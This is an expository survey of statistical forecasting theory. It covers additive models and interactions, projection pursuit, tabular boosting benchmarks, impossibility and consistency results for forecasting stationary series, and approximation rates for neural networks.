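Hastie and Tibshirani cite a proof by Leo Breiman and Jerome Friedman that backfitting converges to the best additive forecast if each step uses exact conditional means, even when the true conditional mean is not additive. Fitting a straight line at each step gives ordinary multiple regression. When inputs depend strongly on one another, several sets of curves may add up to the same forecast, which makes the individual curves hard to interpret.

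### The one-input rate for any number of inputs

Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, defined the closest additive approximation to m as the additive function a that minimises E[(m(X) − a(X))²]. He estimated its curves with splines, which are polynomial pieces that join smoothly. If each curve has smoothness p, the squared error of each estimate shrinks as

n^(−2p/(2p+1)),

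whatever the number of inputs. This is the minimax rate for a single input.

The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs because a bump in one curve affects many cases. With ten evenly spread inputs and 1,000 cases, a tenth of X₁'s range contains about 100 cases, and all of them help to detect a bump in f₁ there, whatever their other inputs.

More inputs still mean more curves to estimate. Horowitz, Klemelä and Mammen (2006), in *Optimal estimation in additive regression models*, proved that in large samples an analyst can estimate each curve as accurately as if all the others were known. If the inputs are independent, the errors of the d curves add up to roughly d times the error of one curve. The table shows the number of cases needed for a total squared error of 0.01 with p = 2 and all other constants set to one.

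| Number of inputs | Additive model | No restriction on m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 |
| 2 | 752 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 2,360 | 31,600 |
| 10 | 5,620 | 10 million |
| 20 | 13,400 | 10¹² |

For the additive model, the 0.01 measures distance from the closest additive approximation, which may itself be far from m. The lecture notes *Additive model pros and cons* add that with very many inputs, the accumulated bias can make each curve less accurate. If only a few curves differ from zero, suitable methods can make the error depend on the number of those curves rather than the total.

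Marginal integration, an alternative to backfitting, first estimates m without assuming additivity and then averages the estimate over all inputs except one. Horowitz and Mammen (2004), in *Nonparametric Estimation of an Additive Model with a Link Function*, point out that the first stage brings back the curse of dimensionality. With five or more inputs, even the least demanding version of marginal integration needs curves with more than two derivatives to reach the one-input rate. Their two-stage method assumes additivity from the start and needs only two derivatives for any number of inputs.

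### The cost of leaving out interactions

Let â be the fitted additive forecast. Its expected squared error has three parts:

E[(Y − â(X))²] = MMSE + E[(m(X) − a(X))²] + E[(a(X) − â(X))²].

The cross terms vanish by the same projection argument as for linear forecasts. The middle part is the variance of the interactions that the additive form cannot represent, and it stays the same however many cases there are. The last part is estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

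Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are now independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. The three terms X₁, X₂ and X₁X₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1 each, so Y has variance 4.

| X₁ | X₂ | Conditional mean | Best additive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

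The outcome is high only when both inputs are positive. An additive forecast can't represent this and misses the conditional mean by 1 in every row. The ceiling R² is 3/4 = 0.75, but no additive forecast can exceed 2/4 = 0.50. With 1,000 cases, estimation error adds only about 0.006 to the additive forecast's mean squared error, while the missing interaction adds 1. An analyst who kept collecting data would see R² settle at 0.50 and might mistake that value for the ceiling.

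Whether two inputs interact can depend on the scale. If m is the product of a positive function of X₁ and a positive function of X₂, its logarithm is the sum of a function of each, with no interaction. For yes/no events, Hastie and Tibshirani fit an additive model to the log-odds, which keeps the forecast probabilities between 0 and 1. Naive Bayes has the same additive form, but it fits each term separately and so double counts overlapping inputs. Fitting the terms together avoids this.

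Hastie and Tibshirani applied this to five-year survival among 306 breast cancer patients, using age, year of operation and the number of affected lymph nodes. They measured fit by deviance, which is based on the logarithmic loss. Straight lines reduced the deviance by 7% and smooth curves by 13%. An earlier formula from other statisticians, which included the product of age and year, reduced it by 15%. The models were fitted to these same patients, so the figures overstate how well the models would forecast survival in new patients.

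### Adding two-input terms

In the example with two signs, adding the product X₁X₂ to the model raises the achievable R² from 0.50 to 0.75. For general inputs, the extra term is a surface f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial Splines and their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling*, split m into a constant, effects of single inputs, effects of pairs and so on, with each effect uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs. If the largest term in the model has r inputs, the squared error shrinks as

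n^(−2p/(2p+r)).

Stone had conjectured this in 1985. *Rates of Convergence of Estimates, Kolmogorov's Entropy and the Dimensionality Reduction Principle* (Nicoleris and Yatracos, 1997) confirmed it for a wider class of models, including products of components, measuring error by absolute instead of squared distance from the true function. The proof assumes independent observations. *Dependence and the Dimensionality Reduction Principle* (Yatracos, 2004) extended the analysis to dependent observations, which matters for time series.

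With pairs, r is 2, which gives the same rate as for simplified vines. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, each with its own surface to fit. Assuming that the surfaces' errors add up, that p = 2 and that the constants are one, fitting all 190 surfaces to a total squared error of 0.01 takes about 2.6 million cases, and fitting ten takes about 32,000. Analysts therefore usually include only selected pairs.

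Stone and colleagues do this by adding terms that improve the fit, deleting those that contribute little, and comparing the resulting models by cross-validation or on separate test data. Their convergence theorems assume the analyst chose the terms in advance, so they do not cover this search. The search can also miss interactions between inputs that are useless on their own, such as the two fair coins.

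### Looking for informative directions

Projection pursuit replaces single inputs with weighted sums of inputs. Friedman and Stuetzle (1980), in *Projection Pursuit Regression*, a report published as a journal article in 1981, approximate the conditional mean by

m(x) ≈ S₁(α₁·x) + S₂(α₂·x) + …,

where each α·x is a weighted sum of all the inputs and each S is a smooth curve. For any candidate weights, the program smooths the current residuals against the weighted sum and records the share of the remaining variance that the curve explains. It searches numerically for the weights with the highest share, subtracts the curve and starts again. It stops when the next direction would explain too little, which in their examples meant less than 10% of the remaining variance. After adding a direction, it readjusts the earlier curves, and this is the step that Friedman and Stuetzle called backfitting.

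Unlike an additive model, this form can represent interactions. For example,

X₁X₂ = ¼(X₁ + X₂)² − ¼(X₁ − X₂)².

Friedman and Stuetzle simulated 200 cases in which the outcome was X₁X₂ plus noise, with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. No additive forecast can explain any of the variance in this outcome. Their program found two directions almost identical to those in the formula, with a quadratic curve for each, and rejected a third direction.

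One direction is enough when the inputs are signs. In the example with a ceiling of 0.75, the conditional mean is 3 when X₁ + X₂ equals 2 and −1 when it equals 0 or −2, so a curve in X₁ + X₂ can reach the ceiling. The same sum works for the two-coin example, because it is 2 or −2 when the coins agree and 0 when they differ.

Directions can also be easy to interpret. In 213 measurements of airborne particles in San Jose, California, the most informative direction was approximately temperature minus wind speed, both on standardised scales. Pollution was roughly constant at low values of this difference and rose steeply and linearly at higher ones.

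Friedman and Stuetzle acknowledged that the method has difficulty when the conditional mean varies equally strongly in all directions. One such function is a circular ridge around the origin, which *Additive model pros and cons* uses to show how badly an additive fit can distort a surface. The number of directions can also become very large, reaching 512 when the formula above is extended to a product of ten inputs.

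According to Nicoleris and Yatracos, Chen showed in 1991 that projection pursuit reaches the one-input rate if m is a sum of curves in at most d directions. Without a limit on the number of directions, projection pursuit does not always avoid the curse of dimensionality, which is to be expected because such sums can approximate any continuous function with enough terms.

### One direction for a whole distribution

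Hall and Yao (2005), in *Approximating Conditional Distribution Functions Using Dimension Reduction*, approximate the conditional distribution of Y given X by the distribution of Y given θ·X, where θ is a list of weights that defines a single direction. Applying projection pursuit to each event "Y is at most y" could give a different direction for every y. They look for one direction that works well for all y.

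To choose θ, they take many spheres in the input space. For each sphere and each threshold y, they compare the share of past cases that both lie in the sphere and have an outcome of at most y with the share that the single-direction approximation implies. They choose the θ that minimises the sum of squared differences.

The squared error in the estimate of θ shrinks as 1/n. Even if θ were known, the squared error in estimating the conditional distribution from one input would shrink more slowly, as n^(−4/5), so in large samples having to estimate θ adds negligible error. However, the estimate converges to the best single-direction approximation, which equals the true conditional distribution only if θ·X contains all the information in X about Y.

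Hall and Yao tested the method on 176 quarterly growth rates of US real gross national product from 1947 to 1991. The inputs were the growth rates of the previous two quarters, and the estimated direction was 0.580Y(t−1) − 0.815Y(t−2). They fitted the model to the first 166 quarters and made 90% prediction intervals for the last ten.

| Information used | Average length of the intervals |
|---|---|
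| Last quarter's growth | 3.51 |
| The chosen direction | 3.22 |
| Both previous quarters, no restriction | 3.21 |

All the intervals contained the actual growth rate. The single direction kept almost all the benefit of adding the second quarter and required only one-dimensional smoothing. But the test covered only ten quarters, and with just two inputs the curse of dimensionality still has little effect on the unrestricted method. Using three or four past quarters brought no significant improvement.

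### Recent comparisons on real data

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used additive model with selected two-input terms. It builds its curves and surfaces by adding up many small corrections from shallow decision trees. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) compared it with LightGBM, which adds up many larger decision trees, and with their own MJBoost, whose terms have the form g(φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + …), a curve applied to a sum of curves. Both LightGBM and MJBoost allow interactions of any order.

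The benchmark has 35 regression tasks with 517 to 72,000 cases and 5 to 116 inputs. MJBoost had a significantly lower test error than the explainable boosting machine on 21 tasks and a significantly higher one on 2. Its root mean squared error was 29% lower on average, so its squared error was about half as large. The published averages imply that LightGBM's root mean squared error was about 18% below that of the explainable boosting machine. Part of the difference may be because the researchers tuned LightGBM but left the explainable boosting machine at its default settings.

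A more direct test is to restrict one method and refit it. Cheon and colleagues did this with MJBoost on seven data sets they had used to design it. The table shows how much the root mean squared error rose on five of them.

| Data set | Additive terms only | Terms of at most two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 12% | 3% |
| California house prices | 23% | 5% |
| Concrete strength | 30% | 3% |
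| Energy efficiency | 215% | 32% |
| Airfoil noise | 248% | 65% |

Across all seven data sets, the average rise was 76% with additive terms and 16% with terms of at most two inputs. Two-input terms therefore removed most of the rise, but what remained was large for airfoil noise, which depends jointly on frequency, angle and other inputs.

Cheon and colleagues also split the fitted MJBoost models for all 35 tasks into effects of single inputs, pairs and larger groups. In the median task, the effects of single inputs and pairs together reproduced 99.2% of the variance of the forecast. Removing the effects of larger groups raised the root mean squared error by a median of 4%, but on four tasks it rose by 252% to 1,981%.

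A small interaction can have such a large effect when there is little noise. Suppose the omitted terms account for 0.8% of the outcome's variance. If the full model's mean squared error is 10% of the outcome's variance, omitting the terms raises the root mean squared error by 4%. If the full model's mean squared error is 0.01% of the variance, omitting them makes the root mean squared error nine times as large. Cutting terms out of a fitted model also exaggerates the loss, because the remaining terms are not refitted. On one split of the airfoil data, MJBoost had an error of 1.10 decibels with all its terms and 3.41 without its higher-order terms. The explainable boosting machine, fitted with two-input terms from the start, had an error of 1.55.

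LightGBM is no longer the strongest unrestricted method. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) rates methods on 44 regression data sets using the Elo system from chess. Kumo-Tabular, a neural network pretrained on many other tables, is rated 1,498, and tuned LightGBM is rated 1,144. On the usual Elo scale, this means Kumo-Tabular would be more accurate than tuned LightGBM in about 88% of comparisons. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten methods on another benchmark, TabArena, were all either pretrained models of this type or highly optimised systems that automate model selection. Two-input models are therefore probably further behind the best available forecasts than the comparison with LightGBM suggests.

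The differences are smaller for yes/no outcomes. Cheon and colleagues found that MJBoost had a lower logarithmic loss than the explainable boosting machine on 17 of 32 such tasks, with a median difference of 0.1%. LightGBM had the best average rank of the three methods, but the differences in rank were not statistically significant. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) likewise describes the explainable boosting machine as competitive with unrestricted tree methods, citing a benchmark of classification tasks.

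A method that allows interactions of any order may still fail to find them. Cheon and colleagues simulated 3,000 training cases with eight inputs, in which the outcome was the product of the first few inputs plus noise with 1% of the product's variance. The explainable boosting machine explained none of the variance when the product had five or six inputs. MJBoost explained about 69% with five inputs and 33% with six, although the highest achievable R² was 0.99 in both cases.

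## Learning to forecast from a single history, 1976 to 2015

The convergence theorems for local averages assume that past cases are independent draws from one distribution. But someone forecasting tomorrow's rainfall has only one history, in which each value may depend on all the earlier ones. In 1975 Thomas Cover asked whether a forecaster who knows almost nothing about the process can learn its conditional mean from such a history.

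For a very wide class of series, some forecasting rules bring the average squared error down to the MMSE. But no rule meets a stricter standard for every series in the class, which is that all forecasts from some point on be close to the conditional mean.

### One record and a growing past

Let Y(t) be the value of the series at time t. The forecaster has seen Y(0) to Y(t−1), so the best forecast is

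m_t = E[Y(t) | Y(0), …, Y(t−1)].

In ordinary regression, the number of inputs stays fixed, and every new case helps to estimate the same function. When forecasting from a single history, the number of inputs grows by one at each step, so the function to be estimated changes every time, and the forecaster has never seen the complete past before. Using only the last N values avoids this problem. If N is 10, a yes/no series has 1,024 possible patterns, and the forecaster can average what followed each of them. But if older values matter, this average converges to the wrong forecast.

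Cover's questions concern a series that is stationary and ergodic. Stationary here means that the probability of any pattern of values is the same at all times. This is stricter than the condition on means and covariances used for linear prediction, and it rules out relationships that change over time, as those in markets may. Ergodic means that in a single endless history, the share of times at which a pattern occurs equals its probability.

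A series that repeats the result of one coin toss forever is stationary but not ergodic, because each history contains only heads or only tails. Györfi and colleagues note that ergodicity is not vital for prediction, since any stationary series is a mixture of ergodic ones and the forecaster sees only one of them.

Neither assumption limits how far back the dependence can reach or guarantees a rate of learning. Even the simple average of an ergodic series can take arbitrarily long to approach its expected value.

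### Forecasting one fixed moment

Cover asked whether a forecaster could make the gap between the forecast and the conditional mean shrink to zero with probability one in two settings. In static forecasting, the moment to forecast is fixed, and the forecaster sees more and more of the past before it. The target is a single number, the conditional mean given the infinite past. In dynamic forecasting, the record starts at a fixed date, and the forecaster must issue a new forecast at every step.

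Donald Ornstein solved the static problem for series with finitely many values in *Guessing the next output of a stationary process* (1978). Paul Algoet extended the solution to much more general values in 1992, and Morvai, Yakowitz and Györfi (1996), in *Nonparametric inference for ergodic, stationary time series*, gave a simpler one. For a series with finitely many values, the simpler method works as follows:

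1. Take yesterday's value, find the last time it occurred before, and write down the value that came next.
2. Take the whole stretch from that earlier occurrence to yesterday as a new, longer pattern. Find its last earlier occurrence and write down what came next.
3. Repeat with ever longer patterns, and forecast the average of the values written down.

The estimate averages past values that each followed a pattern identical to the recent past. As the patterns lengthen, the conditional means given those patterns approach the target, and the noise averages out.

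The method needs an enormous record. In a series of fair coin tosses, a pattern of L tosses recurs after 2^L tosses on average. The first pattern has length 1 and recurs after about 2 tosses, which makes the next pattern 3 tosses long. That one recurs after about 8 tosses, and the next, of length 11, after about 2,048. The fourth pattern is then 2,059 tosses long, and its last occurrence is typically about 10⁶²⁰ tosses back. In *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (1997), Morvai, Yakowitz and Algoet wrote that they knew of no one who had applied a method with this guarantee to real or simulated data.

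### A series that defeats any given rule

David Bailey proved in an unpublished 1976 thesis that the dynamic problem has no solution, and Boris Ryabko sketched a simpler argument in 1988. Györfi and colleagues published a full proof in 1998 because the result was important but not widely known. They showed that for every forecasting rule there is a stationary ergodic series of zeros and ones on which, with probability at least 1/8, the rule misses the conditional mean by at least 1/4 infinitely often.

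The construction starts with a chain on the states 0, 1, 2 and so on. From states 0 and 1, the chain always moves up one state. From state 2 upwards, it is equally likely to move up one state or return to 0. The forecaster sees only a label of 0 or 1, not the state itself.

| State | Next state | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 4, 6, … | one higher or 0, equally likely | 1 |
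| 3, 5, 7, … | one higher or 0, equally likely | 0 or 1, chosen to defeat the rule |

In the long run, the chain spends a quarter of its time in each of states 0, 1 and 2, an eighth in state 3, and half as much in each further state as in the one before.

If the series begins in state 0, its first labels are 0, 0, 1, a combination that occurs only when the chain starts a new climb. Someone who knows the labels can therefore work out the state whenever a 1 appears.

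When the chain first reaches state 4, it returns to state 0, which has label 0, with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves to state 5 for the first time. If state 5 has label 0, the next value is certain to be 0, so the conditional mean is 0. If state 5 has label 1, the conditional mean is 1/2.

The rule must forecast before the chain first visits state 5, so its forecast cannot depend on that state's label. We can therefore work out the forecast first and choose the label afterwards. If the forecast is 1/4 or more, we label state 5 with 0, and the forecast is at least 1/4 too high. If it is below 1/4, we label the state with 1, and the forecast is more than 1/4 too low.

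However, the forecast may depend on the route to state 4, for example on how often the chain fell back. Some routes may lead to a forecast of at least 1/4 and others to a lower one, and no single label makes the forecast fail in both cases. We choose the label that makes it fail on the more probable group of routes. The chain starts in state 0 with probability 1/4, so this group has a probability of at least 1/8.

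We then do the same for state 7 when the chain first reaches state 6, for state 9 when it first reaches state 8, and so on. This gives an infinite list of possible misses, each with a probability of at least 1/8. However far along the list we start, the probability of at least one more miss is at least 1/8, so the probability of infinitely many misses is also at least 1/8.

The argument fixes a forecasting rule first, then constructs a series on which that rule fails. Another rule could forecast this series well, but it would fail on a series constructed to defeat it. More data does not help, because the chain keeps reaching new states.

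Ryabko's own version has three letters instead of two, and its labels are harder to learn. When the chain climbs, it produces either b or c. The probability of b is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on the state, so the forecaster needs many visits to a state to tell which probability applies.

The problem remains even when the conditional mean depends only on the last value, if the series can take infinitely many values. Györfi and colleagues show this by relabeling the same chain so that each value identifies its state. For every rule, there is still some such series on which the rule misses the conditional mean by at least 1/8 infinitely often, again with probability at least 1/8. Independent cases would cause the same difficulty if new input values kept appearing and past cases gave no information about the outcomes at those values.

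### Why the average error can still reach the minimum

Misses of this kind become very rare. Starting from state 0, the chain takes 2^s − 2 steps on average to reach state s for the first time. It needs about a million steps to reach state 20, and by then it has visited only ten new even states. Suppose the forecaster needed ten visits to learn each new label and missed the conditional mean by 1/4 on each of those visits. The hundred misses would add only 0.000006 to the average squared error, compared with an MMSE of about 0.12 for the series, whichever labels we choose.

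Bailey had already noticed that a static method also works forwards, in a weaker sense, if the forecaster applies it at each step to the record so far. Because the series is stationary, the error at time t has the same distribution as the static error with t past values. The probability of a large error at time t therefore tends to zero, and so does the average size of the error over time. Large errors may never stop in a given history, but the share of forecasts with large errors tends to zero.

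As the past lengthens, the MMSE falls towards its value given the infinite past, as it fell from 0.762 towards 0.610 in the moving-average example. *A consistent deterministic regression tree for non-parametric prediction of time series* (2014) cites Algoet's 1994 proof that the long-run average squared error of any rule is at or above this limit with probability one. Algoet also showed that some rules attain it.

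Morvai and Weiss (2011), in *Nonparametric sequential prediction for stationary processes*, proved that a single forecasting rule reaches the limit on accuracy for every stationary ergodic series with finite variance. Earlier results required bounded values or stronger conditions on extreme values. Morvai and Weiss called it an important open problem whether a forecaster can identify in advance a set of times, covering nearly the whole series, at which the forecasts are reliable.

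A forecaster who may skip some forecasts can do better. *Inferring the conditional mean* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) gives a method in which the forecaster issues a forecast only when the entire record up to the previous forecast has repeated. If the series takes only finitely many distinct values, the error at these moments shrinks to zero with probability one. But the waiting times grow as fast as the patterns in the static method, so with fair coin tosses the fourth wait would last about 10⁶²⁰ steps.

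### Rules that need less data

Morvai and colleagues reduced the data requirement by requiring only that the expected error shrink to zero. Given 2²⁰ (about a million) values of a yes/no series, one version of their rule looks for the 1,024 most recent occurrences of the last ten values and averages the values that followed them. This is ordinary local averaging, with the number of inputs growing as the logarithm of the record's length.

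A stronger guarantee requires the pattern to lengthen more slowly. *Forward Estimation for Ergodic Time Series* (Morvai and Weiss, 2005) gave a simple rule whose average error in estimating the conditional mean goes to zero for every stationary series with finitely many values. For some of these series, the forecasts also converge to the conditional mean. This happens when the distant past matters little, so that any two histories with the same last k values have nearly the same conditional mean once k is large. Series with a fixed length of memory meet this condition.

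A series constructed to make a forecasting rule fail need not satisfy this condition. During a long climb, the last k values may not be enough to determine the chain's height, which the next label depends on.

The proof works for patterns of up to 0.1 × log₂ n values in a yes/no series of length n. After a million values, the rule therefore uses only the last one. It would need about 10³⁰ values to use the last ten.

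A different approach avoids choosing the pattern length in advance. Felber, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *Weakly universally consistent static forecasting of stationary and ergodic time series*, run many simple forecasters side by side, such as kernel estimates with different bandwidths and numbers of past values. They average the forecasts with weights

weight of forecaster k ∝ q_k × exp(−S_k/c),

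where q_k is its starting weight, S_k is its total squared error so far, and c is a constant. If all outcomes and forecasts lie between −B and B and c = 8B², then after n steps

average squared error of the mixture ≤ average squared error of forecaster k + 8B² log(1/q_k)/n

for every k. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, with no assumption about probabilities. With B = 1, a thousand forecasters and equal starting weights, the mixture's average error after 10,000 steps is at most 0.0055 above that of the best forecaster.

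Felber and colleagues proved that their static forecasts, which average such mixtures, approach the conditional mean in mean squared error for every stationary ergodic series with finite variance. Daniil Ryabko studies mixtures of this kind under as few assumptions as possible in his book *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020).

### What mixing conditions add

Most theorems about kernel and nearest-neighbour forecasts of time series assume more than ergodicity. They assume that the series is mixing, which means that the distant past and the future are almost independent. One common measure of the remaining dependence is

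α(k) = the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)|,

where A is any event up to some time t and B is any event from time t + k onwards. The series is strongly mixing if α(k) goes to zero as k grows, and many theorems also require it to do so at a certain speed.

Under mixing, a long record is almost as good as a shorter set of independent cases, so analysts can use standard methods and prove how fast the error shrinks. In the autoregression with coefficient 0.95 and Gaussian noise, the correlation between two values falls below 0.01 once they are 90 steps apart. In that series, 10,000 values estimate the mean about as accurately as 256 independent ones would.

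Ergodicity alone does not justify these methods. Györfi and colleagues built an ergodic series with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a partition whose cells shrink in the usual way. With probability at least 1/2, the partition estimate is off from the conditional mean by at least 1/2 infinitely often, because the present value keeps landing in cells that contain no earlier value. This happens even in the static problem with one past value as input. *Learning from dependent observations* (2007) proves that no method can learn the best function for forecasting Y from X on every stationary ergodic series of (X, Y) pairs.

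However, mixing does not solve Cover's dynamic problem, because it limits how long the past matters without limiting how many new situations can arise. From any state, the chain in the counterexample has at least an even chance of reaching state 0 within three steps, so its dependence on the past, measured by α(k), shrinks exponentially.

Mixing is also hard to verify. An analyst cannot estimate the dependence between values 5,000 steps apart from a record of 1,000 values. Even at short distances, α(k) is a maximum over all possible events, including complicated patterns that may appear in the record once or never. Morvai and colleagues wrote in 1997 that there was essentially no method for testing whether a series is mixing, and in 2011 Felber and colleagues still described the conditions as unverifiable in practice. An analyst who assumes mixing gets a rate of convergence, but usually has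 to justify the assumption from knowledge of the process rather than from the data.

### Gaussian series

The counterexample relies on freely chosen labels, which a Gaussian series does not allow. Its conditional mean is a weighted sum of past values, with weights that depend only on the covariances. A referee of the 1998 paper asked whether the dynamic problem has a solution for all stationary ergodic Gaussian series. Györfi and Sancetta still described the question as open in their 2014 paper, *An open problem on strongly consistent learning of the best prediction*, and no solution seems to have appeared since.

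The natural method fits weights to the last k values by least squares and increases k as the record gets longer. Its forecasts have error because they leave out older values and because the fitted weights are inexact. A larger k reduces the first source of error but makes the second harder to control.

Györfi and Sancetta use the series Y(t) = Z(t) − Z(t−1), where the Z are independent standard Gaussian shocks, to show how forecasts from the last k values can fail when k grows slowly. Even with perfect weights, the gap between the best forecast from those k values and the best forecast from the whole record has a variance of about 1/(k+1). With k = 13, a typical gap is 0.27, but the largest over a million steps is above 1. For the largest gaps to shrink to zero too, k must grow faster than the logarithm of the record's length.

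Schäfer gave a partial solution in 2002. If no frequency is missing from the spectrum and the effects of past shocks die out fast enough, using the last n^(1/4) values of a record of length n is enough, or ten values when n is 10,000. Györfi and Sancetta conjecture that no schedule set in advance for k, the number of past values used, makes plain least squares work for every Gaussian series.

The question is already settled for average squared error. *Nonparametric sequential prediction of time series* (2008) combines linear forecasts with different values of k and proves that the average error of the combination reaches the MMSE for every stationary ergodic Gaussian series with mean zero.

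### When the data are not stationary

Few forecasters believe that their data are exactly stationary, but they hope that some stationary model is close enough to forecast well. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015), in *Predicting the outcomes of every process…*, asked whether a single rule can forecast well whenever some stationary model does. They proved that no rule can, even if we judge it only by its average error.

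The reason is that stationary models are flexible enough to fit anything. Take any fixed sequence of zeros and ones, x₁, x₂ and so on. Let a chain move from state j to state j + 1 with probability j²/(j+1)² and otherwise return to state 1, and give state j the label x_j. This chain has a stationary version, and the probability that it climbs from state 1 through n further states without returning is

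(1/4) × (4/9) × … × n²/(n+1)² = 1/(n+1)².

The model therefore gives the sequence a probability that shrinks only polynomially with its length, so the model's average logarithmic loss goes to zero. Its total loss over a million forecasts is at most 41 bits.

Every sequence thus has some stationary model that forecasts it almost perfectly. But for any single rule, we can build a sequence by always choosing an outcome that the rule gives a probability of 1/2 or less. The rule's log loss is then at least one bit per forecast, or at least a million bits in total. Its squared error is at least 1/4 at every step, even though the sequence is fixed and so its MMSE is zero.

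The result changes if we restrict the models to hidden chains with finitely many states. Ryabko and Ryabko point out that one rule can then forecast all data that any such model forecasts well.

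## Neural networks and hidden low-dimensional structure, 1993 to 2026

Projection pursuit builds a forecast from weighted sums of the inputs and fits a separate curve to each sum. A neural network with one hidden layer has nearly the same form, but it uses one fixed curve φ many times:

f(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Mφ(a_M·x + b_M).

Each of the M terms is called a unit. The curve φ may be S-shaped or the ReLU, which is zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. With 20 inputs and 100 units, the network has 2,201 adjustable numbers, called weights. A deep network has several layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next.

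Neural networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality if the conditional mean has a suitable structure. It is much less clear when the usual training methods find that structure.

### Three sources of excess error

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error over n past cases. For any fixed weights, this average approaches E[(Y − f(X))²] as n grows. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, start from the fact that this expected error is the MMSE plus the average squared distance between the network f and the conditional mean m. The MMSE does not depend on the weights, so the best weights bring f closest to m.

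A trained network can still differ from m for three reasons. The network may be too small to reproduce m (approximation error). The weights that best fit a limited sample are not exactly those that bring the network closest to m (estimation error). Training may also stop without finding the weights that best fit the sample (training error).

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proved a bound that contains all three. Let A be the squared approximation error of the best network of the allowed size, and let s be the number of non-zero weights. Let Δ be the expected gap between the average squared error that training reaches on the sample and the lowest that any such network could reach. Apart from logarithmic factors and the number of layers,

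excess error ≤ constant × (A + Δ + s/n).

A larger network lowers A but raises s/n. Schmidt-Hieber also proved that once Δ exceeds the estimation error, the excess error is at least of order Δ, so more data cannot make up for training that stays far from the best fit.

### Barron's class

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified functions that a network with one hidden layer can approximate at a rate that does not depend on the number of inputs. Write the function as a mixture of waves, where f̂(ω) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency and direction ω. The function belongs to Barron's class if

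C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite, so waves of high frequency must have small amplitudes. For inputs within a distance r of the origin, some network with M S-shaped units then has an average squared approximation error of at most (2rC)²/M.

The proof uses random sampling. A function in this class is an average of infinitely many units, weighted by a probability distribution over their directions and positions. If we draw M units at random from this distribution and average them, the squared error is on average a variance divided by M, whatever the number of inputs. At least one set of M units must do as well as the average, so a network with an error at least this small exists.

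The units must be adjustable, because Barron proved that if an analyst fixes M functions in advance and fits only their coefficients, the worst squared error over the class cannot shrink faster than M^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. The number of different waves of the same frequency grows exponentially with d, so a fixed list omits most of them when d is large. With 20 inputs and all constants set to one, a squared error of 0.01 requires 100 adjustable units or 10²⁰ fixed ones.

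In a sequel, Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added the error from limited data. With n cases, the total is at most of order

C²/M + (Md/n) log n.

The best number of units makes the two terms equal, which gives an excess error of order C√(d log n / n). For 20 inputs and an excess error of 0.01, with C and the other constants set to one, this takes about 3 million cases and 100 units. Stone's worst-case rate for functions with a bounded slope would require 10²² cases for the same excess error.

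However, C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Barron notes that it does for many functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, and for many products of the form g₁(x₁)g₂(x₂)…g_d(x_d). For example, if the amplitudes of the waves in each factor add up to 1.5, C for a product of 20 identical factors is at least 1.5¹⁹ (about 2,200) times C for one factor. The approximation bound is proportional to C², so it is at least 4.9 million times as large.

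Smoothness alone guarantees a finite C only if m has many derivatives. With 20 inputs, it is enough that all partial derivatives up to the twelfth order are square-integrable. But for functions that smooth, Stone's formula with p = 12 already gives a rate of n^(−0.55), slightly faster than Barron's. Barron's class is more useful for functions whose C is finite for another reason. For example, if m is a function of a single weighted sum of the inputs, and the weight vector has a fixed length, C does not depend on the number of inputs.

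The theorem also does not show how to find the units. Juditsky and Delyon (2000), in *On Minimax Prediction for Nonparametric Autoregressive Models*, call it "an existence result only". They study a closely related class of functions for forecasting a time series from its last d values. Their method uses a fine grid of all relevant frequencies and fits coefficients while limiting the sum of their absolute values. The squared error shrinks as √(log n / n), and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

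But the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and so does the constant in the error bound. For 20 past values, if the noise's standard deviation equals the limit on the function's size, the constant includes a factor of about 750 million. Juditsky and Delyon consider this constant pessimistic because it allows for series in which the influence of past values fades very slowly.

### Compositions of functions of a few variables

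Engineers build complicated systems from modules, each of which takes only a few quantities as input. With such systems in mind, Bauer and Kohler assumed that the conditional mean has a similar form. At the lowest level, a function takes d* weighted sums of the inputs. At each higher level, functions of d* lower-level results are added together. With d* = 1, this already includes additive models and projection pursuit. If all the functions have smoothness p, a suitable deep network fitted by least squares has an excess error that shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

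n^(−2p/(2p+d*)).

The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

Suppose m has 20 inputs and combines them two at a time. Ten functions each take two inputs, five more each combine two of the results, and so on until one number remains. This takes 19 functions in five layers. The table assumes p = 2 and sets all other constants to one.

| Assumption about m | Rate | Cases for an excess error of 0.01 |
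|---|---|---|
| Smooth in all 20 inputs | n^(−1/6) | 10¹² |
| Built from five-input steps | n^(−4/9) | 31,600 |
| Built from three-input steps | n^(−4/7) | 3,160 |
| Built from two-input steps | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |

As with additive models, the rate improves because many more cases help to detect a bump in a two-input step.

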